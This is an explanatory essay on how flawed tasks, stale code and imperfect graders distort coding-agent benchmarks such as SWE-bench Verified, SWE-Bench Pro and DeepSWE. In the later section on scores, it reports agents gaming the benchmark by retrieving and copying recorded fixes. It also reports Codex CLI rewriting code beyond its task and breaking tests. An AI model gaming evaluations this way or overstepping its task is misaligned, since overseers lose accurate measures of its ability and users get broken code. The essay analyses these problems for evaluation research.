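OpenAI's *SWE-bench Annotation Instructions* told the 2024 reviewers to rate a prompt 1, which is acceptable, if it left blanks to fill in but had a sensible interpretation of what was required. They were to rate it 2, which rules the task out, if it was unclear what a successful solution would look like. Reviewers can apply this distinction in clear cases but may disagree in others. Suppose the invoicing software has two older exports, one that uses semicolons and another that uses commas. One reviewer might say that a careful programmer would copy the export that customers use, while another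 might say that she could only guess.

Reviewers disagree a lot about whether prompts are clear and tests are fair. Bhatia, Oliva and colleagues (2025), in *SPICE*, measured agreement among the reviewers in OpenAI's 2024 screening with Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Alpha was just over 0.2 for the clarity of prompts and 0.41 for the fairness of tests, both below a common minimum of about 0.67 for trusting such ratings. The researchers then spent roughly 880 hours rating 840 other tasks, with weekly meetings to settle disagreements, and never reached that minimum either.

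Their agreement on tests was unusually high in the week when many of the tasks came from a project they had already discussed in depth, and lowest when they worked on SQLGlot, a project whose subject they didn't know well. This makes sense because you can't tell whether a convention settles a question unless you know the convention. A reviewer given only the prompt and the tests, like Aggarwal and Hu's models, can therefore wrongly fault a test or wrongly accept one, as Aggarwal and Hu acknowledge.

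Nearby code can also show that a test is unfair. In one Django task from Aggarwal and Hu's study, a date field crashes when a user submits an enormous year. The only requirement in the issue is that the field stop crashing. For other invalid dates, the field already returns whatever the user typed, so a programmer following the existing pattern would return the typed text here too. The hidden test requires the text `0-0-0` instead, so that solution would fail.

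Standards differ on how unusual a correct solution must be before tests can acceptably reject it. OpenAI's 2024 guide accepted tests that might miss "some unusual solutions". Aggarwal and Hu are stricter and flag a test if it rejects any reasonable fix, even one that few developers would write. Four tasks that earlier reviewers had considered fine failed this standard, one because its test required a list to be in a particular order. Nearly all the top agents pass those four tasks. The tests are arbitrary, but they rarely cause a failure, so flagged tasks shouldn't all be counted as impossible.

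Wang and colleagues avoid some of this guesswork by treating an issue as incomplete only if a project maintainer asked for missing information or the maintainers later agreed to change what the issue required. If an expert on the project couldn't understand the request, an agent probably can't either. But the rule will miss vague tickets that the maintainers understood because they already had the context, and internal tickets are likely to be of this kind.

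### Reviewers who know the answer

The 2024 guide told reviewers to study the original pull request first. It then asked them to imagine that they had only the issue and the code, and to judge whether the issue was clear enough.

Once reviewers have read the solution, it's hard for them to imagine working from the prompt alone. For example, an invoice export might need semicolons in a codebase where one older export uses semicolons and another uses commas. A reviewer who knows the solution will find the export with semicolons and may conclude that the answer was already in the code. She might have thought differently if she had found the one with commas first. This kind of hindsight would lead reviewers to count too few prompts as underspecified. It can't have hidden every problem, since the guide uses the scikit-learn task as an example of a vague issue, but it may help explain how so many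 bad tasks got through a screening that was meant to be overcautious.

No one seems to have measured how knowing the answer affects human reviewers' verdicts. Aggarwal and Hu tested the effect on their two models by showing them the reference fix for 138 tasks. This changed the combined verdict on five tasks, while rerunning the original prompt changed it on six, so knowing the answer made no measurable difference. That is mildly reassuring about audits by AI, but it is little evidence about human reviewers.

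Seeing an agent's failed attempt may make a reviewer more likely to fault the task. In Latent Space's *The End of SWE-Bench Verified*, OpenAI researcher Olivia Watkins says she believes the 2026 reviewers could look at models' solutions. She adds that a flaw is much easier to find with a capable agent's best effort at hand than by reading the task alone. Dan and colleagues' results support her. They had an AI agent compare each prompt with its tests and reference fix, and had another model study strong agents' failed runs. The study of failed runs flagged 54 tasks, 39 of which the comparison had missed. But a reviewer who sees a polished attempt may also blame the test for the agent's mistake.

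Scale tested each prompt it rewrote by asking an engineer who had seen neither the original task nor the reference fix to write a solution from it. Scale kept the new prompt only if that solution passed the hidden tests. This shows that at least one competent person can get from the prompt to an accepted change, but the tests could still be unfair to another engineer who makes a different, equally reasonable choice and fails.

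## What does out-of-date code do to a task?

People call a coding task stale for at least four reasons. The code's dependencies may have changed, so the tests no longer run. The repository may contain old comments, dead code or wrong instructions, which the agent follows. The company's standards may have changed, so it would no longer merge the reference fix. Or the tasks may no longer resemble the work the company's engineers do. These problems need different checks, and some of the failures they cause are agent errors.

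### When the tests stop working

A benchmark can freeze the company's code at the base commit, but that code relies on packages, build tools and websites that other people keep changing. One SWE-bench Verified task, from the documentation tool Sphinx, has tests that fetch a page from w3.org. According to the AI company Poolside's *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), the site now rejects the request, so a correct fix fails the tests. Eight tasks from the Requests library call a public test server that sometimes returns errors under heavy load.

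Rerunning the reference solution is the way to check for this. If it passed when the task entered the benchmark but fails now, an agent's failure on the task is not evidence about the agent's ability. Reading the task is a much weaker check. When Buchanan and colleagues had inexpensive AI models label the faults in Terminal-Bench 2.0, the models agreed moderately well about mismatches between instructions and tests (a kappa of 0.60, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). On faults caused by outside changes, kappa was only 0.21 to 0.41. The reference solution broke in every such case the researchers found, so they rely on rerunning it.

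The rerun must use the setup that will grade the agents. Every reference fix in the new SWE-Bench Pro passed on Scale's own setup. But *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (2026) reran the fixes for 80 of the original tasks and found five that failed in the same way under the old and new versions because of the environment.

A failed rerun also doesn't prove that the code's age caused the failure. In *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026), 23 of 50 reference fixes failed, partly because the study's own grader couldn't run some projects' tests. Attributing a failure to age requires showing that the same fix still passes in the old environment. *TimeMachine-bench* (2026) rebuilds old environments by installing packages as if on a chosen date.

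Running a task on an old version of the code may be impossible inside a large company, which Jha and colleagues call the "time travel" problem. At Meta, command-line tools and compilers expire after 30 to 365 days, and services such as code search index only recent code. Reversing one old change in today's code avoids this for a while, but later edits increasingly conflict with that change. Once it can't be reversed cleanly, the task has to be dropped. Jha and colleagues don't say how quickly this happens, and there seems to be no published rate of loss for any private benchmark.

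Some failures in an old environment are fair because the agent could have avoided them. An agent that calls a function found only in a newer version of a package could have checked the installed version or run its own code. *TimeMachine-bench* makes this kind of problem the task by having agents update old code to work with newer packages.

### Old instructions

Many repositories contain a file, often called `AGENTS.md` or `CLAUDE.md`, that tells coding agents how to work on the project. The harness gives it to the model at the start of every session. Treude and Baltes (2026), in *Context Rot in AI-Assisted Software Development*, used an automated checker to search these files for references to code that no longer exists. The checker flagged references in 23% of 356 public repositories. Of 50 flagged references that one author inspected, 32 were out of date.

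Any single reference is unlikely to go stale soon. *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (2026) followed 44,732 references to file paths that were correct when written, and about 1% went stale each month. Developers had fixed or removed 61% of the stale ones by the end of the study. These figures cover only paths, which are much easier to check than advice about how to write code.

Whether a stale line in an instruction file makes an agent fail seems to depend on whether following it causes a visible error. In *When Instruction Files Go Stale*, Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues (2026) tested three real stale lines from open-source projects, each in three versions: left stale, corrected and removed. Two Claude models then fixed 22 small bugs under each version, in 732 runs altogether. The first line gave a test command for a folder that had moved, and agents used the old path in 78 of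 80 runs. The second named an old folder in a procedure, and agents used it in 55 of 80 runs. The third gave an outdated file location that the tasks didn't require, and agents never used it.

The agents fixed the bug in nearly every run, whichever version they had. The old folders no longer existed, so the agents looked elsewhere and typically recovered within two tool calls. But in 19 of Claude Sonnet 5.5's 40 runs with the stale test command, its first check of its own fix ran no tests. The wasted effort might cause failures on harder tasks or under a tight time limit, but these bugs were too easy to test that.

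An outdated convention is more dangerous because the code still runs. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (Xu and Wu, 2026) tested two agents on 40 small Python projects, built so that the instruction files specified one convention while the code used another, such as `print` instead of logging. Each agent had to add a feature to each project. The agents followed the file in 90.1% of their choices. One of them, Claude Code, pointed out the conflict in 79 of 80 runs but still usually followed the file.

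Xu and Wu then added one sentence to the user's instructions, telling the agent to follow existing code when documentation disagrees with it. The share of choices that matched the code rose from 4.2% to 91.4%. So if a hidden test requires the code's convention, an agent that can easily write the required code may still fail because it ranks the documentation above the code. It's also hard to call that ranking a mistake when the company wrote the instruction.

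Other failures in the same experiment are easier to blame on the agent. Codex CLI was asked only to add a new feature, but in 20 of its 80 runs without the extra sentence, it rewrote existing code to match the file. The project's original tests then failed in 17 of those 20 runs.

Deleting a wrong instruction helps less than correcting it. In *The Working Set of a Coding Agent*, Mohammadi, Klein and colleagues (2026) gave agents a correct written standard, a wrong one, or none. Agents wrote the code the better way in 100% of decisions with the correct standard, 33% with no standard and only good existing code to learn from, and 0% with the wrong standard.

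### Old comments and dead code

There is less evidence about comments, and most of it is indirect. *CodeCrash* (2025) describes one case in which GPT-4o, now an old model, worked out a function's output correctly, then gave a different answer because a false comment said that one step had no effect. Pan, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Talking to Itself While Coding*, found that inserting comments written for a different problem reduced models' success on the first attempt by 20.8%. But those comments had never been true of the code, whereas a stale comment was once true and may still look plausible.

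Agents find it hard to tell dead code from live code. In *RepoClean*, Yuan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) put deleted code back into current versions of 34 Python projects, where it broke tests that had passed. The agents had to remove the old code without damaging anything else. GPT-6 Astra, the best of seven models, fully succeeded on 23% of the 200 tasks. The tasks required deleting an average of 257 lines across 16 files, so the 23% doesn't mean that agents usually miss a single unused function. On a smaller set of tasks, three models removed 28 to 37 percentage points less of the old code when the instructions didn't explicitly ask for a cleanup.

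Nobody seems to have measured how often agents copy dead code into new work, or how many benchmark failures come from real comments that are out of date.

### The invoice export with a disused helper

The owner of a private benchmark can investigate a single suspicious failure by correcting the stale passage and rerunning the agent. Suppose someone has repaired the invoice task's prompt so that it gives the name and location of `export_invoices_csv`. (Otherwise the import error would hide everything else.) The prompt still doesn't mention semicolons, but the software already has exports for payments and customers, and both use them. The repository also contains this helper, which nothing has called for years:

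```python
# Use this helper for every CSV export.
def rows_to_csv(rows):
    return "\n".join(",".join(map(str, row)) for row in rows)
```

The agent finds the helper and copies its code into the new function. The exported file has commas, so the hidden test fails.

To find out whether the helper caused this, the owner makes three copies of the repository. The first keeps the helper as it is. In the second, the comment now says "Disused. Current exports use semicolons." The third has no helper. The prompt, hidden tests, model and harness stay the same. The owner reruns the reference fix in each copy, to make sure the edits haven't broken anything, and then runs the agent 20 times in each, since a single run could go either way. The results might look like one of these invented rows:

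| Passes with the helper as it is | Passes with the comment corrected | Passes with the helper deleted | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 of 20 | 18 of 20 | 17 of 20 | The helper misled the agent |
| 4 of 20 | 18 of 20 | 5 of 20 | The agent doesn't work out the semicolons unless told |
| 4 of 20 | 5 of 20 | 4 of 20 | Something else is wrong |

The third copy is necessary because the new comment both withdraws bad advice and reveals the answer. Without that copy, the owner couldn't tell the first two rows apart.

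Even in the first row, the failure may be fair. A good engineer who found the helper would search for code that calls it, find none, and look at how the current exports work. The agent could have done the same. But if the payments and customers exports didn't exist, the helper would be the only example in the repository, so copying it would be sensible and the failure would be a false rejection. The rerun shows what caused the failure, but someone still has to judge whether the repository contained enough evidence for the agent to avoid it.

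The case is harder when an `AGENTS.md` file also includes an instruction to use the helper. An employee who noticed the conflict would probably ask a colleague, but an agent in a benchmark usually can't. The fairest fix is to correct the file or state the separator in the prompt, unless the benchmark is meant to test how agents handle conflicting instructions.

### When the standards have moved

Suppose the company now requires an apostrophe before any exported value that begins with an equals sign, because a spreadsheet might run the value as a formula. An agent that adds the apostrophe could fail an old test that expects the value unchanged, while an agent that reproduces the original fix could pass with code the company would reject. Rerunning the reference fix wouldn't reveal the problem, because the fix still passes its own tests.

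A real case close to this one is the flipt task whose tests predate the correction of the "is not one of" operator.

The owner can look for such tasks by asking a current maintainer whether she would approve the reference fix today, without telling her that it was once merged. If she wouldn't, she should also say which rule changed and when, because maintainers sometimes reject merged human fixes for reasons unrelated to age. The old test can still be fair if the prompt or the surrounding code makes the old rule clear, since engineers who maintain an older release have to follow its conventions even when they would write new code differently.

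No one seems to have measured how often changed standards cause false failures. The closest work is *CI-Repair-Bench* (2026), which periodically reruns its tasks with the projects' automated checks. When it has to replace an obsolete tool and the new version finds more problems, it adds the smallest necessary changes to the reference fix. The fix then passes the current tools' checks, but a maintainer also cares about things that no tool checks, such as whether the company still wants the feature to work that way.

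### When the work has changed

An outdated mix of tasks can make a benchmark's overall failure rate a poor guide to current work, though it doesn't make the result on any single task wrong. Suppose an agent fails 20% of bug fixes and 50% of new features. On a benchmark with 60% bug fixes and 40% features, its failure rate is 32%. If the team's work is now 30% bug fixes and 70% features, the same agent would fail 41% of it.

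The owner can check for this by sorting recent merged changes and the benchmark's tasks into the same categories, then comparing each category's share. If the shares differ, weighting the results by the current shares gives a better estimate, as in the example. Weighting can't correct for kinds of work that the benchmark leaves out. Jha and colleagues' filters exclude documentation changes and changes that affect only the user interface. They also keep only about 60% of the tasks that remove dead code, because deletions rarely come with a test that fails before the change.

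Refreshing the tasks is the more thorough remedy. Gaba and colleagues chose recent changes partly to avoid out-of-date code, and Fullscript plans to draw new tasks from its repository periodically. *SWE-bench Goes Live!* (2025) continuously draws new tasks from public code, using an agent to build the environment for each one.

But when the tasks change, a higher score may mean only that the new ones are easier. Jha and colleagues suggest comparing results on tasks that stay in the benchmark from one version to the next. Someone comparing this year's model with last year's may therefore prefer the old tasks, provided the reference fixes still pass. No one appears to have published figures on how quickly a company's mix of work changes or how much that affects an agent's score.

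## How far do flawed tasks shift the failure rate?

The share of an agent's failures caused by flawed tasks depends on how capable the agent is, as well as on how many tasks are flawed. An unfair test can only wrongly fail an agent that did the work correctly, so the same flawed tasks may account for a sixth of a weak agent's failures and most of a strong agent's.

### Tasks that reject every correct change

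Take a simplified benchmark in which a share q of the tasks have tests that fail any correct change an agent writes. The grader is always right about the other tasks. The agent writes a correct change for a share p of the tasks, and does equally well on flawed and sound ones. It passes only when its change is correct and the task is sound, so:

observed failure rate = 1 − (1 − q)p

Suppose 30 of 100 tasks are flawed, and the agent writes correct changes for 40 of the 100. On average, 28 of these changes are for sound tasks and pass, while the other 12 are for flawed tasks and fail. The agent's failure rate is 72%, and 12 of the 72 failures, or 17%, are correct changes. The table repeats the calculation for two better agents.

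| Correct changes per 100 tasks | Recorded passes | Recorded failures | Failures caused by flaws | Share of failures caused by flaws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 28 | 72 | 12 | 17% |
| 80 | 56 | 44 | 24 | 55% |
| 95 | 66.5 | 33.5 | 28.5 | 85% |

As an agent improves, flawed tasks cause a larger share of its remaining failures. They also make its progress look smaller. Between the last two rows, the agent's real failures drop from 20 to 5, but its recorded failures drop only from 44 to 33.5.

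The weakest agent in the table fails all 30 flawed tasks, but it would have failed 18 of them under fair tests too. The flaws therefore account for 12 failures, or 17% of the agent's total. Counting all 30 would overstate that share as 42%.

### Tests that also pass wrong changes

Real graders make false acceptances as well, so the calculation needs two error rates:

- a is the share of correct changes that the grader fails.
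- b is the share of wrong or incomplete changes that the grader passes.

An agent's passes then consist of the correct changes that the grader accepts and the wrong ones that get through:

observed pass rate = p(1 − a) + (1 − p)b

Rearranging this gives the agent's true success rate:

p = (observed pass rate − b) / (1 − a − b)

Suppose the invoicing company's benchmark records a pass rate of 52%, and an audit finds that a is 20% and b is 10%. Then p = (0.52 − 0.10) / (1 − 0.20 − 0.10) = 0.42 / 0.70 = 60%. Out of 100 attempts, 60 are correct and the grader fails 12 of those. The other 40 are wrong and the grader passes 4 of them. The recorded failure rate is 48% and the true one is 40%.

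False rejections and false acceptances partly cancel out in the total, so a failure rate can be accurate even when many individual verdicts are wrong. With the same a and b, an agent that gets a third of the tasks right would have about seven of each per 100 attempts, and its recorded failure rate would be exactly right. The recorded rate would be too low for a weaker agent and too high for a stronger one.

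The formula, called the Rogan–Gladen estimator, comes from a 1978 epidemiology paper. Researchers use it to estimate how many people have a disease from the results of an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to scores given by LLM judges.

### When the correction breaks down

The formula divides by 1 − a − b, which gets smaller as the grader gets worse. In the invoice example it is 0.7, so a one-point error in the observed pass rate becomes a 1.4-point error in p. If it were 0.1, the same error would become ten points. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, recommends reporting 1 − a − b before anyone relies on a corrected score.

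Small audits also make the corrected rate imprecise. Measuring b requires collecting changes that are known to be wrong and counting how many the grader passes. If the invoicing company collects 20 and the grader passes 2, its estimate of b is 10%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1% to 32%. Putting those two values into the formula gives a true success rate between 42% and 65%, even if a is known exactly. The corrected rate can also be impossible. When *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) applied the formula to film recommendations, one of the error rates rested on only three labelled examples, and three of the four corrected rates were below zero.

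The most serious problem is that a and b can differ between models. An agent that names functions the way the company's developers do will have fewer false rejections than an equally good agent that doesn't. Fiedler compared two models on biology questions, using other models as judges. For one judge, 1 − a − b was 0.38 on one model's answers and 0.09 on the other's. On these questions, correcting both models' scores with the same error rates produced a confident estimate that the worse model was better.

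The owner of a private benchmark can avoid some of this by sampling each agent's recorded passes and failures separately and reading them. If about 4 of the 52 passes are wrong and 12 of the 48 failures are correct, the true success rate is about 52 − 4 + 12, or 60%. This estimate depends on a large enough sample and on reviewers who can recognize a correct change, and the review has to be repeated for every new model.

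### How a model can score 80.3% when 30% of the tasks are broken

OpenAI found 82 faulty tasks in SWE-bench Verified, so at least 16.4% of the benchmark's tasks are flawed. A model's failure rate could still be lower than that, because the model may solve some of the faulty tasks. The best score at the time was 80.9%, or about 95 failures. If that model failed all 82 faulty tasks, they would make up 86% of its failures. But GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the reviewers had considered almost impossible. If all 31 were among the 82, and the top model solved them too, faulty tasks would make up 53% of its failures.

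OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the 731 public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro were broken, but also reported that the best score on the public set had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. That score is above the "noise ceiling" of about 70% mentioned in *SWE-Bench Pro Is Broken. So Is Your Procurement Logic* (2026), a blog post by the software company Hyrax, so 70% cannot be a ceiling on scores.

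A model that scores 80.3% has passed 587 of the 731 tasks. OpenAI's two reviews found 200 and 249 broken tasks, which leaves 531 and 482 others. Even if the model passed all the others, it must also have passed at least 56 broken tasks by the lower count, or 105 by the higher one.

Some broken tasks are easy to pass because their tests check too little. OpenAI's AI agents named low test coverage as the main fault in about 30 tasks, and its engineers did so in about 69. These tasks alone don't explain the score, because by either count the model must also have passed at least 26 to 36 tasks with some other main fault, such as an overly strict test or an underspecified prompt.

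It may have passed some of these by happening to make the same arbitrary choice as the developer, such as the extra space in the Open Library task.

Agents can also find the recorded fix and copy it. A copied fix matches the function names, error messages and other arbitrary details that strict tests check, so it passes. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor and the coding model Composer, investigated this in June 2026. In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Cursor researcher Jain reports that an AI auditor judged that 63% of Claude Opus 4.8's passes on SWE-Bench Pro came from retrieving the fix. When Cursor blocked access to the recorded fixes, Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and Composer 2.5's fell from 74.7% to 54.0%.

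Cursor has an interest in the result because it makes a private benchmark, CursorBench, and argues that private code avoids the problem. But its own model, Composer, had the largest drop in the study. Restricting internet access may also have removed documentation that the agents were using legitimately, so copied fixes may not account for the whole drop. Even with the restrictions, the score of 73.0% is above the supposed ceiling of 70%, so copying can't fully explain why scores exceed it.

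Probably far fewer than 30% of the benchmark's tasks reject all independent work. *One to More, More to One* (2026) excludes 113 of the 731 tasks (15.5%), choosing only those with published, specific evidence of a fault. If those 113 tasks were impossible and the rest were fair, the highest possible score would be 84.5%.

We can't tell from these figures how many of the top model's 144 failures were due to the model rather than to flawed tasks. At least 200 tasks are broken, so all 144 failures could be on broken tasks. It's also arithmetically possible that none of them are, if the model passed every broken task. To find out, someone would have to match each failure to a verdict on that task, but OpenAI hasn't published its verdicts on individual tasks.

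### Datacurve's audit

Another way to measure the effect of flawed tasks is to check individual attempts instead of the tasks themselves. Datacurve, a startup, did this in May 2026 when it released DeepSWE, a rival to SWE-Bench Pro. Epoch AI describes DeepSWE as 113 original tasks from 91 open-source repositories, graded by hand-written tests that check what the program does rather than how the developer wrote it.

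According to VentureBeat, Datacurve drew 30 random tasks from each benchmark and ran ten combinations of model and settings three times on each task. That makes 900 attempts per benchmark. An LLM judge then decided whether each attempt had really solved the problem. (Such judges make mistakes of their own.) The results were:

| Error by the benchmark's tests | SWE-Bench Pro | DeepSWE |
|---|---|---|
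| Failed a correct change | 24% | 1.1% |
| Passed a wrong change | 8.5% | 0.3% |

VentureBeat writes that SWE-Bench Pro's tests "rejected correct solutions 24 percent of the time", but this 24% must be a share of all verdicts rather than the value of a. The same is true of the 8.5% for wrong solutions that passed, because the two figures add up to roughly the overall error rate of 32% given in the article. If the tests had rejected 24% of correct solutions and passed 8.5% of wrong ones, the overall error rate would be between those two figures.

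This makes a and b considerably higher than they look. The article doesn't give the sample's pass rate, but suppose it was 50%. Then of every 100 attempts, 50 failed, including 24 correct ones, so nearly half of the recorded failures would be false. The other 50 passed, including 8.5 wrong ones. In total, 65.5 attempts were correct and 34.5 were wrong. The tests failed 24 of the 65.5 correct attempts, so a would be 37%, and passed 8.5 of the 34.5 wrong ones, so b would be 25%.

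The 24% is also less certain than a rate based on 900 independent attempts, because the attempts cover only 30 tasks and an unfair test tends to reject many correct attempts at the same task. If the attempts were independent, the margin of error would be about three points either way. In the extreme case, where the verdicts on each task are either all right or all wrong, it is about 15 points.

Datacurve stood to benefit from finding that its competitor's tests were wrong a third of the time and that its own were almost never wrong. But it published the DeepSWE tasks, the agents' attempts and the grading software, and other people have since used them to check its claims.

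### What others found in DeepSWE

Kim (2026), in *Auditing DeepSWE*, ran the reference solutions through their own tests within days of the release. All 113 failed at first, and Kim found that the test machine lacked a necessary plugin. When Kim tried again, four still failed, even when run alone. Kim left the cause open, since the tasks, unreliable tests or changes in outside software could each explain these failures.

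In June, Datacurve released a new version that fixed dependencies that had changed and removed some unreliable tests. *DeepSWE v1.1* (2026) reports that pass rates and model rankings stayed close to the original results, so these faults seem to have had little effect on the scores.

A much bigger challenge comes from Yao and colleagues, who searched for false acceptances and rejected 1,240 of 2,848 passing attempts on DeepSWE. This lowers the overall success rate from 45.7% to 25.8%. The rejected attempts make up 19.9% of all 6,236 attempts, whereas Datacurve found false acceptances in 0.3%. On SWE-Bench Pro, the equivalent figures are 15.0% for Yao and colleagues and 8.5% for Datacurve. Datacurve therefore found a far lower rate of false acceptances on DeepSWE than on SWE-Bench Pro, while Yao and colleagues found a higher one.

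The audits' results probably differ partly because they use different standards of correctness. Yao and colleagues reject an attempt for any broken requirement. DeepSWE's tasks offer more chances to break one, because its reference solutions add an average of 668 lines of code, compared with 120 for SWE-Bench Pro. Datacurve asked its judge whether the attempt solved the problem, so the judge may have accepted changes with a minor omission. The true success rate p depends on which standard the owner adopts. A company that would merge the change and fix the omission later should use a more lenient standard than a company whose software controls medical equipment.

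Yao and colleagues checked only passes, so their corrections could only lower the success rate on SWE-Bench Pro, which fell from 51.4% to 36.4%. If Datacurve's figure of 24% false rejections also applied to those attempts, the corrected rate would be 51.4 − 15.0 + 24, or 60.4%, higher than the recorded 51.4%. The two audits used different attempts and different standards, so 60.4% isn't a serious estimate. But it shows that an audit that checks for only one kind of error can move the score in the wrong direction.

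### When the better agent gets the lower score

If two agents have the same a and b, flawed tests shrink the measured gap between them but don't reverse it unless a and b add up to more than 100%. With the rates in the invoice example, a true lead of ten points is measured as seven.

The ranking of two agents can reverse when the error rates differ. Suppose a benchmark has 80 sound tasks and 20 whose tests require an arbitrary function name. Agent X is the better programmer, but agent Y more often picks the function name the developer chose, perhaps because it saw similar code in training.

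| | Agent X | Agent Y |
|---|---|---|
| Correct changes on the 80 sound tasks | 64 | 60 |
| Correct changes on the 20 strict tasks | 16 | 15 |
| Correct changes on strict tasks that also have the right name | 2 | 12 |
| True success rate | 80% | 75% |
| Recorded pass rate | 66% | 72% |

Y scores six points higher than X, although X does five more tasks correctly. Correcting both scores with a shared error rate still leaves Y ahead. The tests reject 17 of the two agents' 155 correct changes, or 11%, and applying that rate to both gives X 74% and Y 81%. Only separate error rates, 17.5% for X and 4% for Y, put X ahead.

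False acceptances can have the same effect. In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) wrote stronger tests for SWE-bench Verified and used them to recheck 11,041 changes that had passed the original tests, all from the 30 leading agents. The new tests rejected 19.8% of them. The top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which put it in fifth place. The runner-up's score fell less, from 77.4% to 65.4%, and it took the lead.

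Stronger tests can be unfair too. Yu and colleagues found that their own tests for 53 of the 500 tasks depended on details of the reference fix, and corrected them. Their new ranking reflects those corrections but still doesn't account for correct changes that the original tests rejected.

Access to recorded fixes can also change how models rank. Jain reports that Composer 2.5 led Claude Opus 4.6 by 79.2% to 76.3% on SWE-bench Multilingual, a set of tasks in several programming languages. Once the models could no longer access the fixes, Opus 4.6 led by 76.1% to 71.6%.

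Some audits remove suspect tasks instead of correcting the scores. In *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) used an AI agent to look for faulty tasks in 168 benchmarks. Removing the tasks it flagged in SWE-bench Verified raised average performance by 9.9% and changed the ranking of some models. Human reviewers checked a sample of 25 serious faults that the agent had found in that benchmark and fully confirmed 23. Removing tasks avoids estimating a and b, but some of the increase could come from the remaining tasks being easier or covering different work.

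Flaws matter most to a ranking when the scores are close. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) reports that the two leading entries on SWE-bench Verified each solve 396 of the 500 tasks, and the next six are within 14 tasks of them. It compared 29 pairs of leading entries and could not reliably separate any pair. OpenAI's 82 faulty tasks far outnumber the 14 that separate first place from eighth, so the order of the top eight could depend entirely on which agents happened to pass the faulty ones.

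## What can a human baseline settle?

In an audit, people read the tasks and judge whether they are fair. A company can also measure how well people do on them. A human baseline is the result that qualified people, or known human work, get on the same tasks under the same grader. But researchers use the term for at least four measurements, each suited to a different question.

### Four measurements with one name

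The most direct human baseline comes from giving engineers the agent's prompt and grading their work with the same hidden tests. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), a proposal for comparing AI systems with people, recommends giving both the same response format and tools. It also recommends a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, but most of them would fail tasks on a company's code because they can't program. An engineer who got the one-line invoice prompt would probably name her function something other than `export_invoices_csv` and fail on the import, as the agent did.

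A company can also resubmit human work that it has already merged. If the hidden tests grade the work, it is certain to pass, because a task enters the benchmark only if the reference fix passes those tests in the before-and-after check. Resubmission is informative when a person or an LLM judge grades the work, since either might reject it.

Another option is to ask experts to read each task and judge whether it's solvable, as OpenAI did in its 2024 screening of SWE-bench. This takes little effort, but readers miss problems that emerge when somebody attempts the task. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, gives an example in its August 2025 *Research Update*. It had read 18 tasks from open-source projects and concluded that the instructions were clear and required no private knowledge. One task was to write a function, `forEach`, that runs a given piece of code on every item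 in a list. An agent's version returned the list and skipped empty slots, while the original developer's did neither, and METR's reviewer couldn't tell from the instructions which behaviour was right. The tests happened to check neither point, so the ambiguity didn't affect the agent's result.

Finally, people use "human baseline" to mean the time a task takes a person. That time shows how big the job is, but not how many people tried and failed or whether the tests would have accepted another good solution.

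### When people and agents get different results

The table covers the first kind of baseline, in which a person and an agent attempt the same task with the same prompt and tests.

| | Agent passes | Agent fails |
|---|---|---|
| Person passes | The task is possible, though its tests may be too weak | The prompt and code were enough for somebody, so the failure is probably the agent's own |
| Person fails | The agent may be better at the task, may have remembered or found the answer, or may have got past a weak test | The task may be broken or just hard, and the two results can't show which |

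A task that the person passes and the agent fails is the best evidence against the agent, but it isn't proof, because the person may have been lucky. An engineer who likes long names could write `export_invoices_csv` by chance. Luck is a much less likely explanation if two people pass independently.

GPT-5.2's pass on the Django task with the `edit_only` parameter probably belongs in the bottom-left cell, since OpenAI's reviewers thought the task was almost impossible without knowing the answer. As agents improve, though, more tasks will be in that cell simply because the agent was better than the person.

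A task may be sound even if both the model and the human fail it. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa and colleagues (2025) measured how long paid professionals needed for a set of software and research tasks. On the longer tasks, often fewer than half of the attempts succeeded. Yet somebody, in many cases a member of METR's own staff, had completed each task from the instructions provided.

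Many of the failures had little to do with the tasks. Some people lacked the necessary expertise, and others gave up for unclear reasons, possibly boredom or an interruption. The pay scheme also encouraged contractors to guess quickly or give up early so they could move on to tasks where they expected to earn more. Kwa and colleagues calculated that the contractors succeeded half the time on tasks of about an hour and a half, although METR was willing to pay them for up to eight hours per task.

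Conversely, an insider's success doesn't prove that a task is fair. One of the invoicing company's developers might pass because she once answered customers' complaints about commas and because she names functions the way her team always has. Her success would show that the task can be done, but the agent didn't have her knowledge and couldn't ask her for it.

### Contractors and maintainers on METR's own code

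Kwa and colleagues took five recent issues from one of METR's internal repositories and split one in two, which made six tasks. The repository's maintainers had fixed all six as part of their normal work, and outside contractors who were new to the code attempted four. Maintainers then graded the contractors' and models' changes by hand, as if reviewing pull requests. A score of 1 meant they could merge the change as it was, 0.75 that they could merge it despite small flaws, 0.25 that it needed minor changes first, and 0 that it needed a fundamental rewrite.

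| Task | Maintainer's time | Contractor's time | Contractor's score | Best model's average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 minutes | 81 minutes | 1 | 0.875 |
| 8 | 20 minutes | 113 minutes | 0.25 | 0 |
| 9-2 | 5 minutes | 69 minutes | 1 | 1 |
| 11 | 5 minutes | 93 minutes | 0.75 | 0.02 |

Kwa and colleagues report that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers. The low end of that range comes from task 8, where the contractor's change still wasn't fit to merge. On the three tasks that contractors completed, they took about 14 to 19 times as long (in one case on a slightly different version of the task).

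Task 11, which required adding simple comments to ten Python files, belongs in the top right of the two-by-two table. The contractor completed it, but the models never did in about 30 runs, so missing information is unlikely to explain their failures. The models were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, which newer models have long since surpassed.

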